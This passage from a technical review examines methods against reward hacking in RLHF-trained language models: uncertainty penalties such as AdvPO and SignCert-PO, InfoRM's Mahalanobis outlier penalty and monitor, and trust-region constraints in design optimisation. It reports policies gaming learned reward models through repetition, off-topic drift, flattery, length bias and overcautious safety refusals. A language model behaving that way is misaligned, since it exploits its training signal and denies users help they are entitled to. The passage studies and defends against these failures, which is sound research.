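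The proof also assumes that the preference pairs are independent draws from the SFT distribution, on the grounds that developers typically build preference data from SFT responses. In the experiments, however, the team trained the SFT models on ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared conversations, and the reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, whose responses came from other language models. The covariance of SFT responses therefore describes different text from the preference data on which the reward model's uncertainty depends.

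This mismatch can make the penalty too small or too large. Suppose the SFT model often writes bulleted lists but the preference pairs rarely contain them. Lists would be close to the SFT mean and receive almost no penalty, even though the reward model was trained on few examples of them. A style that was common in the preference pairs but rare in SFT responses would receive a large penalty, even if the reward model scored it accurately.

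Using SFT responses for the comparisons would not fully close the gap, because both responses in a pair normally answer the same prompt. Features that depend mainly on the prompt, such as its topic, then nearly cancel in the difference. V therefore reflects only the variation among answers to the same prompt, while a covariance pooled over all prompts also includes the variation between prompts. If 95% of a feature's variance is between prompts, the pooled covariance overstates the relevant variance twentyfold. If only that feature changes and it is uncorrelated with the others, the penalty is about 4.5 times too small relative to the bound. The penalty could therefore be too small for an answer that drifts off topic, since its features may be typical of responses in general but very unusual for its prompt.

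The proof therefore supports the penalty for a linear reward model trained on unrelated pairs of SFT responses. The reward model in the experiments was not linear and was not trained on such pairs. The penalty can still work for other reasons, and the team reports good results with it.

### AdvPO, an earlier penalty based on the training data

One way to remove the mismatch is to build the matrix from the reward model's own training data. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, did this with a method called AdvPO. Let e be the last-layer features of a response, where the reward is linear. Their margin of error is:

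b · √(eᵀM⁻¹e), where M = λI + the sum of e eᵀ over all responses in the preference data

Here λ is a small constant that keeps M invertible. Developers can compute the inverse once in advance, so evaluating the margin during training takes little computation and does not require storing several reward models.

The supporting theorem assumes an infinitely wide network, and its bound adds a constant for errors in the features. Zhang and colleagues drop this constant when comparing responses because it is the same for every response. However, the constant is only an upper limit on those errors, and the actual errors can differ between responses and change which one ranks higher.

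M also sums over single responses instead of the differences between paired responses, so it can treat a direction as well covered when the comparisons gave no information about it. In Zhu and colleagues' example, every comparison is between the responses (1, 1) and (1, 0), so no number of comparisons reveals anything about the weight of the first feature. Yet with 10,000 such pairs, AdvPO's formula gives a new response (2, 0) a margin of only 0.02b.

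AdvPO applies the worst case to the policy as a whole. It compares the policy with a set of reference responses, which can be any acceptable answers, such as those that annotators preferred. Let g be the policy's average feature vector minus that of the reference responses. The worst-case lead over the references is:

ŵ · g − b · √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

During training, each response loses reward in proportion to eᵀM⁻¹g, so the deduction depends on whether the response moves the policy further in the direction it has already drifted. A response that moves it the other way can gain reward, even if the response itself is unusual. Zhang and colleagues proved that this penalty is less pessimistic than penalising each response separately, using the same inequality that undermines the equivalence proof above.

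They first tested the method with simulated preferences. A reward model with 13 billion parameters supplied the gold reward, and the proxy and the policy had 7 billion parameters each. They flipped 30% of the labels at random and removed the KL penalty to provoke severe over-optimisation. Under proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. The margin of error grew as the two rewards diverged, and it tracked the gap better than disagreement among three smaller reward models did, especially on Reddit summaries. With AdvPO, the gold reward stayed high and the policy remained close to the SFT model.

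The second test used reward models trained on human preferences and a light KL penalty. The team compared responses to 200 prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data and to 100 Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and three people voted whenever its two verdicts differed or it declared a tie. The table gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses for the first method in each row.

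| Comparison | Dialogue (win / tie / loss) | Summaries (win / tie / loss) |
|---|---|---|
| Per-response penalty against PPO | 33.5 / 39.5 / 27 | 50 / 20 / 30 |
| AdvPO against PPO | 31 / 49 / 20 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| AdvPO against PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| AdvPO against AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 33 / 30.5 | 74 / 9 / 17 |
| AdvPO against per-response penalty | 36 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |

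The per-response penalty, which uses the same margin for each response separately, is the closest of these methods to a Mahalanobis penalty. Against PPO, it won 67 dialogue comparisons and lost 54. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur more than a quarter of the time. The result on summaries is stronger, with 50 wins and 30 losses.

Much of AdvPO's large advantage on summaries seems to come from the reference responses. Without them, AdvPO lost to the full version by 57 points, the same margin as PPO. When PPO also had them, AdvPO's lead shrank to 16 points. Zhang and colleagues note that the reference summaries were of high quality, while the reference dialogues varied in quality.

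Some of AdvPO's advantage over PPO may also come from better checkpoint selection. For PPO, the team chose the checkpoint with the highest validation reward, which is risky when the reward model is open to over-optimisation. For AdvPO, they also required that the margin of error was not rising continuously.

Later work has questioned both the practicality of AdvPO and its advantage. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that M requires the reward model's training data, which developers often lack when they use somebody else's reward model. Their alternative, SignCert-PO, asks how far the last-layer weights would have to change before a response that scores above the average for its prompt scored below it, or the reverse. If A is the response's lead over that average and h − h̄ is the corresponding difference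 in features, the answer is:

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

SignCert-PO multiplies the lead by 1 − ε/Δ, which reduces its size by ε · ‖h − h̄‖. This is the same Cauchy–Schwarz bound with a sphere of plausible weights instead of an ellipsoid, so it requires no covariance matrix. The method also compares each response with others to the same prompt, which keeps variation between prompts out of the distance.

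Ono and colleagues tested SignCert-PO against AdvPO and three other methods on summarisation and instruction-following, using Pythia and Qwen2.5 models. SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in most settings, as judged by a gold reward model. Because SignCert-PO uses no covariance matrix, this result casts some doubt on how much the matrix contributes to AdvPO, although the two methods differ in other ways too.

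### Errors outside the margin

The margin of error covers uncertainty about the weights of a linear reward, but not the possibility that the reward is nonlinear. Gao and colleagues' example of length shows the difference. Let t be an answer's length in standard deviations above average, and suppose that its true reward is t − t²/10. Nearly all the training answers have lengths between −2 and 2, where a straight line with a slope of about 1 fits well. With enough comparisons, the slope might be uncertain by only 0.05. For an answer at t = 10, the estimate is 10 and the pessimistic lower bound is 9.5, but the true reward is zero.

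More data of the same kind makes this worse, because the margin shrinks while the error at t = 10 stays the same. An unsquared penalty with the theoretically correct weight would then let the optimiser lengthen its answers indefinitely, since under a linear model there is no reason to stop. A larger weight guards against curvature, which the proof assumes is absent. Using one may be sensible, but the developer then has to choose it by judgement or experiment.

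Pessimism also fails to correct biases that the annotators share. The weights w\* in the proof explain the annotators' choices, and may differ from the weights that describe good answers. If annotators consistently give an extra 0.3 points for each standard deviation of length, regardless of quality, the fitted weights will converge to values that include this bonus. As the number of comparisons grows, the ellipsoid shrinks around those values, which reduces the penalty without removing the bias.

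*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) attributes reward hacking both to noisy annotations and to systematic biases such as length or style. The margin of error accounts for the noise but not the biases. Training several reward models and penalising their disagreement has the same limitation, because the models all learn from the same labels. Ono and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that policies trained against such ensembles still exploit spurious features when all the models agree on them.

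## Penalising outlying responses during language-model training

The most direct test of a Mahalanobis penalty in language-model training is in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. The method has three parts:

- InfoRM, a reward model that represents each response as a short vector
- IBL (information bottleneck latent regularisation), a penalty on the Mahalanobis distance of that vector from the vectors of SFT responses
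- MOP (Mahalanobis Outlier Probability), the share of a policy's responses whose distance exceeds a threshold

With GPT-4 as the judge, policies trained this way gave much better responses than those trained on an ordinary reward model. Most of the improvement came from InfoRM. The penalty added a substantial gain on harmful requests and a small one on ordinary requests.

### A reward model with a bottleneck

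An ordinary reward model computes its score from thousands of activations, some of which reflect properties, such as length, that merely tend to accompany good answers. In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed computing the score from a much smaller representation, called an information bottleneck. Training penalises the amount of information this representation carries, so details that don't help predict people's choices should drop out.

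The encoder is a language model with an extra final layer. For each response, it outputs a mean mᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ for each of 128 or 256 features. The model samples the response's latent vector from the Gaussian with those means and standard deviations, and a small network called the decoder converts the vector to a score. The randomness limits how much information the vector carries about the response, because two responses whose means differ by less than the noise have nearly the same distribution of latent vectors.

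For a comparison in which people preferred response A to response B, the loss is:

−log P(A preferred to B) + β · (K(A) + K(B))

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. K is the KL divergence between the response's Gaussian and a standard Gaussian prior:

K = ½ · Σ (mᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − log σᵢ²)

A feature with mᵢ = 0 and σᵢ = 1 for every response adds nothing to K and carries no information. Encoding a response at mᵢ = 2 with σᵢ = 0.5 adds 2.3 nats to K, or 0.23 to the loss at β = 0.1, the weight that worked best. Training therefore keeps a feature informative only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the added penalty.

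The prior acts on each response in the preference data separately, so the latent vectors of SFT responses need not form a Gaussian cloud.

The bottleneck had little effect on the reward model's accuracy on data similar to its training data, and improved it on other data. With Llama2-7B as the base model, InfoRM and a standard reward model both predicted about 74% of held-out choices in Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. On RewardBench, a benchmark built from other data, InfoRM scored 68.7% and the standard model 64.9%. The gap was smaller with Qwen2.5-7B, where InfoRM scored 78.5% and the standard model 77.3%.

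### The size of the penalty

IBL subtracts γ · d(x) from the reward, and the team chose γ = 0.1. If the 128 features were Gaussian, an ordinary response would have a distance of about 11.3 and lose 1.1 points of reward. A response at the 99% threshold, a distance of 13.0, would lose 1.3 points. The difference of 0.17 points corresponds to only a 54% preference under the Bradley–Terry formula. A response at a distance of 40 would lose 2.9 points more than an ordinary one, enough to cancel a reward lead that corresponds to a 95% preference. At this weight, IBL mainly affects responses far beyond the threshold.

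The penalty also seems too weak to hold the policy at the mean. For a linear reward, it would do so only if the reward's standard deviation among ordinary responses were below 0.1, and reward models' scores usually vary much more. With a weight of 0.1, a change lowers the penalised reward if it adds more than ten units of distance per point of reward gained.

Calculating the Mahalanobis distance takes little compute. The reward model already produces the latent vector, and if Σ is inverted in advance, as in AdvPO, each response needs only about 16,000 extra multiplications for 128 features. A KL penalty requires running the SFT model on every response.

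### Hacked responses as outliers

The idea for IBL came from examining where bad responses fall in the latent space. The team fine-tuned four base models (Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B), optimised them with PPO and collected their responses to prompts from 15 datasets. GPT-4 then labelled a response as reward-hacked if it had any of these faults:

- it severely repeated itself
- it refused to answer out of excessive concern about safety
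- it strayed far from the question

One hacked response to a question about weird Christmas traditions gave three examples and then a long run of good wishes, some repeated almost word for word.

For all four models and all 15 datasets, the hacked responses had much larger Mahalanobis distances than the policies' other responses, which stayed close to the SFT responses. GPT-4's labels seem fairly trustworthy, because *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the same labelling method and found over 95% agreement with people.

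However, the labels cover only conspicuous faults. SFT responses seldom repeat themselves at length or go off topic, so responses that do should stand out. A fluent, relevant answer about a nonexistent study would be labelled normal. The result is good evidence that the distance detects degenerate text, but weak evidence about whether it detects errors in text that looks ordinary.

The team compared three distance measures using Llama2-7B and AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. Only the Mahalanobis distance separated the hacked responses from the rest. The two groups overlapped heavily under Euclidean distance, and nearly all the responses had a cosine distance near zero.

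If the SFT vectors had matched the standard Gaussian prior, Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances from their mean would have been almost identical. The SFT vectors must therefore vary much more in some directions of the latent space than in others, and the hacked responses probably differ from them in directions where SFT vectors vary little.

Outliers did not reliably indicate hacking in a standard reward model's representation, where responses were more scattered and some outliers were normal. The team concluded that IBL and MOP are suitable only for InfoRM's latent space. The evidence for this is a two-dimensional plot, which can distort the distances between high-dimensional vectors. Applying a Mahalanobis penalty to a standard reward model would have been a more convincing test, but none of the training comparisons does this.

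### Counting the outliers

MOP uses the distance to monitor a whole training run. For each response, the team calculates the probability that a chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom would exceed the squared distance. MOP is the share of responses for which this probability is below a chosen level, such as 1%. With 128 features and a 1% level, a response counts towards MOP if its squared distance exceeds 168. If the SFT vectors were Gaussian, about 1% of fresh SFT responses would exceed this threshold.

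When the policy trained on a standard reward model, MOP was low at first and then rose sharply as outliers appeared. It stayed low throughout training with InfoRM, with or without IBL. The low values under IBL are poor evidence of less hacking, because IBL directly penalises the distance that MOP measures. MOP would also be low if the policy exploited the reward model without moving far from the mean.

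Two adjustments make the 1% figure hard to interpret. The team keeps only SFT responses inside a high-probability ellipsoid, so that the remaining ones look more Gaussian. If the responses were already Gaussian, dropping the outermost 5% would reduce the variances by only about 1%. If they had heavy tails, the filter would drop many unusual but legitimate SFT responses, and MOP would count similar responses from the policy as hacked. The team also applies a mapping that preserves local structure and makes hacked responses easier to distinguish. Measuring MOP on SFT responses not used in the fit would show the actual false-alarm rate.

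The team used MOP to choose β and γ for Llama2-7B. MOP rose late in training when either weight was below 0.1 and stayed low when both were 0.1 or above. Raising γ normally reduces MOP whether or not the responses improve, so MOP can help set a minimum weight but not a maximum. The team chose 0.1, the smallest value that suppressed the outliers, to constrain the policy as little as possible. GPT-4's preferences also favoured this choice, with win rates highest at β = 0.1 and γ = 0.1.

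MOP can also signal when to stop training. The team trained Llama2-7B on a standard reward model and used MOP to pick the stopping point. On AlpacaFarm and Anthropic-Helpful, the resulting policy had a higher win rate against the SFT model than policies trained without early stopping, including one with a KL penalty. This tests MOP more fairly than the low values under IBL do, because the reward here did not penalise the distance and GPT-4 judged the outcome.

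For an earlier index, Miao and colleagues (2024) grouped a policy's responses into clusters in InfoRM's latent space. They measured the Euclidean distance from the centre of each cluster to the nearest SFT response, multiplied it by the number of responses in the cluster and added up the results. In one run on a standard reward model, this index jumped between steps 600 and 700, when outliers appeared. They proposed stopping training when the index changed by more than ten times its average previous change. Euclidean distance can therefore be informative in this space if it is measured from the nearest SFT response.

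### Separating the penalty from the reward model

The main experiments measured the quality of the policies' responses. Half of the training prompts came from Anthropic-Helpful, which contains ordinary requests, and half from Anthropic-Harmless, which contains attempts to elicit harmful answers. The team tested the policies on held-out prompts from both sets, on AlpacaFarm, and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a second collection of unsafe requests. GPT-4 compared each pair of responses twice, with the order swapped.

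The table gives the results for Llama2-7B as percentages of wins, ties and losses for the first method in each row. The standard reward model in the first two rows was used without a KL penalty.

| Comparison | Anthropic-Helpful | AlpacaFarm | Anthropic-Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRM against standard | 58.5 / 27.6 / 13.9 | 55.1 / 29.3 / 15.6 | 63.6 / 28.8 / 7.6 | 65.1 / 27.7 / 7.2 |
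| InfoRM with IBL against standard | 59.8 / 29.3 / 10.9 | 56.0 / 32.5 / 11.5 | 65.8 / 27.8 / 6.4 | 67.4 / 26.3 / 6.3 |
| InfoRM with IBL against InfoRM | 28.2 / 47.6 / 24.2 | 28.6 / 43.8 / 27.6 | 39.2 / 44.5 / 16.3 | 41.3 / 40.6 / 18.1 |
| InfoRM with IBL against InfoRM with KL | 57.0 / 30.0 / 13.0 | 40.6 / 40.8 / 18.6 | 30.0 / 45.8 / 24.2 | 31.5 / 41.2 / 27.3 |

The first two rows are very similar. On Anthropic-Helpful, InfoRM's lead over the standard model (wins minus losses) was 44.6 points without IBL and 48.9 points with it. InfoRM therefore accounts for most of the large wins over a standard reward model.

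Both policies in the third row trained on InfoRM, so that comparison isolates the penalty. On Anthropic-Helpful, the policy with IBL led by only 4 points. Even with 1,000 test prompts, two equally good policies would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. On Anthropic-Harmless, the lead was 23 points, which is hard to attribute to chance unless the test set was very small.

The other base models show the same pattern. The next table gives the lead of InfoRM with IBL over InfoRM alone, in percentage points.

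| Base model | Anthropic-Helpful | AlpacaFarm | Anthropic-Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 4.0 | 1.0 | 22.9 | 23.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 5.0 | 3.9 | 25.7 | 25.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1 | 7.2 | 21.7 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.4 | 13.2 | 15.2 | 18.2 |

The penalty helped in all 16 cases. Its lead averaged about 6 points on the two sets of ordinary requests and 22 points on the two sets of harmful ones. InfoRM's own lead over the standard reward model averaged 46 and 62 points, respectively.

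This fits the win rates measured during training, which tracked how often GPT-4 preferred each policy's responses to those of the SFT model. With the standard reward model, the win rate fell in the later stages. With InfoRM, it held up on ordinary requests but still declined somewhat on Anthropic-Harmless. Adding the IBL penalty largely removed that decline, so the penalty helped most where over-optimisation remained.

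A run with two helpful prompts for every harmful one gives some further support. The team expected this mix to cause less hacking, and IBL led by only 8.7 points on Anthropic-Harmless and by 2.3 points on Anthropic-Helpful. The smaller lead may partly reflect a different starting model from the one in the main results, though. This run's figures for InfoRM against the other methods match the 2024 results to within 0.2 points, and those came from Vicuna-7B.

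With Llama2-7B, policies trained on InfoRM gave much shorter responses than those trained on the standard reward model, and adding IBL shortened them further. This makes GPT-4's verdicts a little more convincing, since language models used as judges often favour longer answers. IBL also brought some improvement when the team both trained and tested on Reddit summarisation, the task that Stiennon and colleagues had studied.

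GPT-4 supplied both the judgements and the hacking labels, so they still share a weakness. If GPT-4 penalises repetition or unnecessary refusals especially heavily, it will label such responses as hacked and also rate them lower in comparisons, so the agreement between the two results is not independent evidence. Both would also miss any false statement that GPT-4 failed to detect.

### The comparison with a KL penalty

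The last row of the Llama2-7B table compares IBL with the usual KL penalty, again with InfoRM as the reward model for both. IBL led by 44 points on Anthropic-Helpful but by only 6 on Anthropic-Harmless. For the other three models, it led by 34 to 46 points on Anthropic-Helpful and by 4 to 6 on Anthropic-Harmless.

Together with the comparison against InfoRM alone, these figures suggest that a KL penalty achieves most of IBL's benefit on harmful requests but makes answers to ordinary requests much worse. The team attributes this to the KL penalty restricting the probability of every token, which discourages even harmless changes in wording. IBL allows any change that keeps the latent vector near those of SFT responses.

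The large lead on ordinary requests may also depend on the strength of the KL penalty. The team chose its weight by hand from eight values between 0.0001 and 1. With Llama3-8B, InfoRM led the standard reward model on Anthropic-Helpful by 20 points when the standard model had no KL penalty and by 51 points when it had one. The penalty apparently made the policy trained with the standard model worse, so it was probably too strong for ordinary requests.

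In 2024 experiments with Vicuna-7B, Miao and colleagues compared InfoRM with a standard reward model under KL penalties of several weights. InfoRM's lead on Anthropic-Helpful was 51 points at a KL weight of 0.1 and 30 points at 0.001, so the choice of weight can make a large difference. Comparing IBL and KL over a range of weights for each would show whether IBL offers a better trade-off or whether the chosen KL weight was unsuitable for half the prompts.

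The KL results also qualify the claim that InfoRM consistently outperforms other reward models. On Anthropic-Harmless, a standard reward model with a KL penalty beat InfoRM without one for two of the four base models. InfoRM won 29.7% of comparisons and lost 37.8% with Qwen2.5-7B, and won 25.1% and lost 27.3% with Llama3-8B. Adding IBL reversed both results, to 33.9% wins and 27.1% losses with Qwen2.5-7B, and 42.1% wins and 18.8% losses with Llama3-8B. On harmful requests, InfoRM therefore still needed some kind of penalty during reinforcement learning, and IBL worked well as that penalty.

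### Tests with other measures of quality

The main experiments had no gold reward, so they could not show directly whether true quality fell while the learned reward rose. The 2024 paper included such a test, but only for InfoRM without IBL. Miao and colleagues used a reward model based on Vicuna-7B as the gold reward and trained proxies of up to 1.4 billion parameters on its labels. With the standard proxy, the gold score eventually fell while the proxy score kept rising, and this was worse when they flipped 25% of the labels. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising with or without the flipped labels.

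An outside group obtained less favourable results for InfoRM, again without IBL. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train policies from two 8-billion-parameter language models and measured their accuracy on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge, programming and other skills. Policies trained with InfoRM averaged 62.8% and 55.3%, no better than the baselines at 62.8% and 55.7%. The group's own method, which trains the reward model to ignore a named bias such as length, averaged 66.2% and 59.3%. These results do not contradict GPT-4's comparisons, which reflect overall preference rather than the correctness of answers.

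Li and colleagues also tested InfoRM on flattery. They added the sentence "Yes, you are right." to some training responses, varying how often the preferred response contained it. InfoRM predicted preferences more accurately than a standard reward model in all nine settings, by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. Their own method did better than InfoRM in eight of the nine.

One objection to InfoRM is that compressing the representation is not guaranteed to remove any particular bias, because nothing in the loss identifies the bias. A bias that annotators share helps predict their choices, so it can survive the compression.

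No independent group seems to have tested IBL yet. The closest comparison comes from the energy-loss paper, by largely the same team, which used a much simpler penalty. Energy loss is the sum of the absolute activations entering the policy's final layer minus the sum of those leaving it. Miao and colleagues found that it increased during reinforcement learning, most of all in responses GPT-4 labelled as hacked. They therefore penalised the absolute difference between the policy's energy loss and the SFT model's on the same prompt.

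With Llama3-8B and InfoRM, adding this penalty beat InfoRM alone by 29 points on Anthropic-Helpful, 45 on Anthropic-Harmless and 22 on AlpacaFarm. IBL's leads with the same base model were 5, 26 and 4 points. The figures come from separate experiments, so they do not establish that the simpler penalty is better, but they suggest that a single number per response, with no covariance matrix, might prevent the same kinds of hacking.

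## Tests on design problems where the true objective is known

The language-model tests used GPT-4's verdicts as a proxy for answer quality. Design problems allow a more direct check, because researchers can choose a mathematical function as the true objective, fit a model to noisy samples of it, optimise the model, and calculate the true value of the resulting design. Shi and colleagues did this in the same paper as the wine example, comparing a Mahalanobis constraint with five other ways of keeping an optimiser near its data. The Mahalanobis constraint did much better than no constraint and ranked fourth of the six. Its rank is hard to interpret because the team centred the data on the true optimum.

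### How the experiment worked

The seven objectives are standard test functions for optimisation software. Beale and Peaks have two input variables, Griewank and Powell four, Quintic five, Qing eight and Rastrigin ten. The goal is to minimise them, and the true minimum of each is known.

For each function, Shi and colleagues drew 1,000 designs from a Gaussian centred on the minimum, with a randomly generated covariance matrix. They calculated the function's value at each design and added noise with the same variance as the values. They made ten such datasets per function and fitted a linear regression, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and a neural network to each dataset, which gave 210 instances.

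An optimiser then looked for the design with the lowest predicted value. Even without a constraint, it had to keep each variable within its recorded range. The team reported two measures for each constraint:

- the share of the gap between the unconstrained solution's true value and the true minimum that the constraint closed
- the reduction in prediction error, which is the difference between the predicted and true values at the chosen design

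### The six constraints

- **Mahalanobis distance:** the design must be within the hard limit described earlier, set at the 95% chi-squared threshold.
- **Isolation forest:** random splits divide the data into smaller and smaller boxes, and every tree in the forest must need more than five or six splits to reach the design's box, because unusual designs tend to be alone after only a few.
- **One-class support vector machine:** a sum of bell-shaped bumps centred on some of the recorded designs must exceed a learned threshold.
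- **Nearest neighbour:** the design must be close to at least one of the 10% of recorded designs with the best outcomes.
- **Convex hull:** the design must be a weighted average of recorded designs.
- **Principal components:** the design must lie almost exactly on a flat surface through the mean, which leaves out the direction in which the standardised data vary least.

The principal-component constraint comes from a penalty that Mistry and colleagues proposed in 2021, and is closely related to the Mahalanobis penalty. Their method standardises each variable, finds the main axes of the data, and keeps the few that account for most of the variance. The penalty is a weight λ times the squared length of the part of the design along the other axes. Unlike the squared Mahalanobis distance, it does not penalise movement along the axes that are kept.

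In the earlier example with two features and a correlation of 0.9, if the method keeps only the diagonal where both features rise together, the point (2, −2) has a penalty of 8λ. The points (2, 2) and (20, 20) have no penalty, although their squared Mahalanobis distances are 4.2 and 421. Shi and colleagues also tried the original penalty in place of the constraint and got very similar results.

### Results

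| Constraint | Gap closed | Prediction error removed | Better / worse than no constraint (instances) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 73.0% | 81.6% | 194 / 15 |
| Support vector machine | 62.1% | 75.2% | 172 / 38 |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.2% | 62.5% | 173 / 30 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 46.2% | 52.4% | 159 / 36 |
| Convex hull | 43.9% | 49.9% | 146 / 36 |
| Principal components | 21.3% | 23.3% | 95 / 74 |

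The benefit depended heavily on the type of model. With neural networks on the Powell function, whose minimum is zero, the Mahalanobis constraint reduced the average true value of the designs from 9,026 to 1,137. With random forests, it reduced the average from 689 to 451. A random forest's predictions are averages of recorded outcomes, so they can't fall outside the range of those outcomes, which probably left the constraint less to correct.

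A harder standard is to beat the best design already in the data. Shi and colleagues reported the average true value of the recorded design with the lowest noisy outcome. The Mahalanobis constraint gave a better average in only three of the 21 combinations of function and model, the same three in which the unconstrained search did. The isolation forest did so in twelve. In most of these problems, then, an engineer would have done better to reuse the best recorded design than to optimise with a Mahalanobis constraint.

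Problems with the Mahalanobis constraint were quick to solve, however. On the Powell function, most instances took less than two seconds with any constraint other than the support vector machine. With linear models, the support vector machine constraint took nearly the full hour allowed, and on the largest problems the solver sometimes found no solution.

The team no longer singled out isolation forests in the abstract of the 2024 journal version, *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Optimization over Pre-Trained Predictive Models*. They wrote only that their three new constraints, including the Mahalanobis one, compared favourably with earlier approaches.

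### Why the ellipsoid trailed on Gaussian data

The ellipsoid's fourth place is surprising, because an ellipsoid is the natural boundary for Gaussian data. Poor covariance estimates are an unlikely cause, since the team had hundreds of designs and at most ten variables. Shi and colleagues do not explain the result, so what follows is inferred from their settings and figures.

The ellipsoid most likely did worse because it was larger than the regions that beat it. At the 95% threshold it accepts nearly all ordinary designs. With a linear model, the optimiser goes to the edge of its allowed region, which here is 2.4 standard deviations from the mean with two variables and 4.3 with ten. The true minimum was at the mean, so a smaller region would have given better designs.

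The other constraints were probably stricter. Shi and colleagues trained the support vector machine with the scikit-learn library, whose default setting leaves about half the recorded designs outside the boundary, and they do not mention changing it. An ellipsoid containing half the data would have had a radius of 1.2 instead of 2.4 with two variables, and 3.1 instead of 4.3 with ten. The isolation forest constraint requires every tree to accept the design. If each of 100 trees independently rejected 1% of ordinary designs, only 37% would pass them all. Real trees overlap in what they reject, so the true share would be higher, but Shi and colleagues did not report it.

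The nearest-neighbour constraint had a different advantage because it used the recorded outcomes, which the Mahalanobis distance does not. The 10% of designs with the best recorded outcomes would tend to be near the minimum, despite the noise.

The size of the allowed region could also explain the results against the convex hull. The Mahalanobis constraint did better than the hull in most combinations with two or four variables, and worse in all nine with five or more. The hull of 1,000 Gaussian points extends a little over three standard deviations from the mean in any one direction, regardless of the number of variables. The ellipsoid's radius is smaller than that with four variables and larger with five.

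The linear models give the strongest evidence that the results depended mainly on the region each constraint allowed. A linear function has no minimum in the middle of the data, so it cannot guide an optimiser to one. Yet with linear models on the Quintic function, the isolation forest reached an average true value of 47, compared with 2,686 for the Mahalanobis constraint and 3,941 for no constraint. The model contributed almost nothing to that difference, so the isolation forest must have kept the optimiser much closer to the centre.

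A fairer test would set every constraint to accept the same share of held-out designs, so that any remaining difference would come from the shape of the accepted region. The current ranking is weak evidence of whether an isolation forest's region has a better shape than an ellipsoid.

### Removing the data around the optimum

Data at the optimum might make the problem too easy, so Shi and colleagues ran a second experiment with 1,500 designs per dataset and deleted those close to the true minimum. The cutoff distance was half the square root of the variables' total variance.

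The table shows the average true values with neural networks. Lower is better, and the minimum is −6.55 for Peaks and zero for the rest.

| Constraint | Beale | Peaks | Griewank | Powell | Quintic | Qing | Rastrigin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,713 | −0.99 | 1.03 | 5,059 | 3,789 | 2,273 | 262 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 138 | −2.99 | 0.51 | 911 | 267 | 120 | 103 |
| Isolation forest | 5 | −3.76 | 0.18 | 162 | 148 | 63 | 111 |

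The Mahalanobis constraint again helped on every function, and on Rastrigin it did slightly better than the isolation forest. But with random forests, the constraint made the average outcome worse on Beale, from 53 to 154, and on Powell, from 502 to 750.

Even after these designs were deleted, the remaining ones surrounded the minimum on all sides, so their mean was still very close to it. In both experiments, a rule that ignored the model and returned the mean of the recorded designs would have come close to the true minimum nearly every time. The experiments therefore favour any constraint that pulls towards the mean, and exaggerate its advantage over using no constraint.

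The deletion may also have removed almost no designs on the larger problems. If the variables were uncorrelated and had equal variances, it would remove 22% of the designs in a two-variable problem but less than 1% in a ten-variable problem. Unequal variances would raise these figures.

With the best designs deleted, the isolation forest beat the best remaining design in 17 of the 21 combinations, and the Mahalanobis constraint did so in five. Four of the isolation forest's 17 successes used linear models, which again could not have located the minimum.

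Engineers usually optimise because they suspect that the best design is unlike their average one. In *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) identified the mismatch between the recorded data and near-optimal designs as the dominant source of error in such problems. They related the part of the error that no method can remove to how far the near-optimal designs are from the data. Neither of Shi and colleagues' experiments put the optimum off to one side of the data. If the best design were five standard deviations from the mean of a single variable, a 95% limit would stop the search at 1.96, even if the model were accurate all the way to the optimum.

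### How good the models were

Many of the fitted models predicted poorly. Shi and colleagues measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in held-out outcomes that a model explains. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than always guessing the average. The linear models, which made up a third of all instances, had average scores between −0.02 and 0.06. Random forests scored from 0.15 to 0.45, and neural networks scored from 0.07 to 0.44 except on Beale, where a single outlier made the score negative (−0.30).

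This is partly because the noise had the same variance as the true values, so even a perfect model would have scored only about 0.5 on the noisy outcomes. By that standard, the random forests and neural networks did fairly well on several functions. The linear models did so badly on held-out data that few engineers would optimise them. Including them probably made the benefit of constraints look larger than it would be with a model worth using.

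### A rerun with better models

In *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, Zhu and Burer (2024) ran 37,800 experiments on the same seven functions, with less noise and more accurate models. In half of the experiments, they drew the designs uniformly from a box instead of clustering them around the minimum. They did not test a Mahalanobis constraint, but their results show how much the ranking depends on the set-up.

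The isolation forest did much worse than before. For uniform designs, the table gives the median prediction error at the chosen design, relative to a search limited only by each variable's recorded range.

| Constraint | Beale | Griewank | Peaks | Powell | Qing | Quintic | Rastrigin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | 0.97 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Isolation forest | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.47 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
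| Extended hull | 0.09 | 0.49 | 1.02 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.68 |

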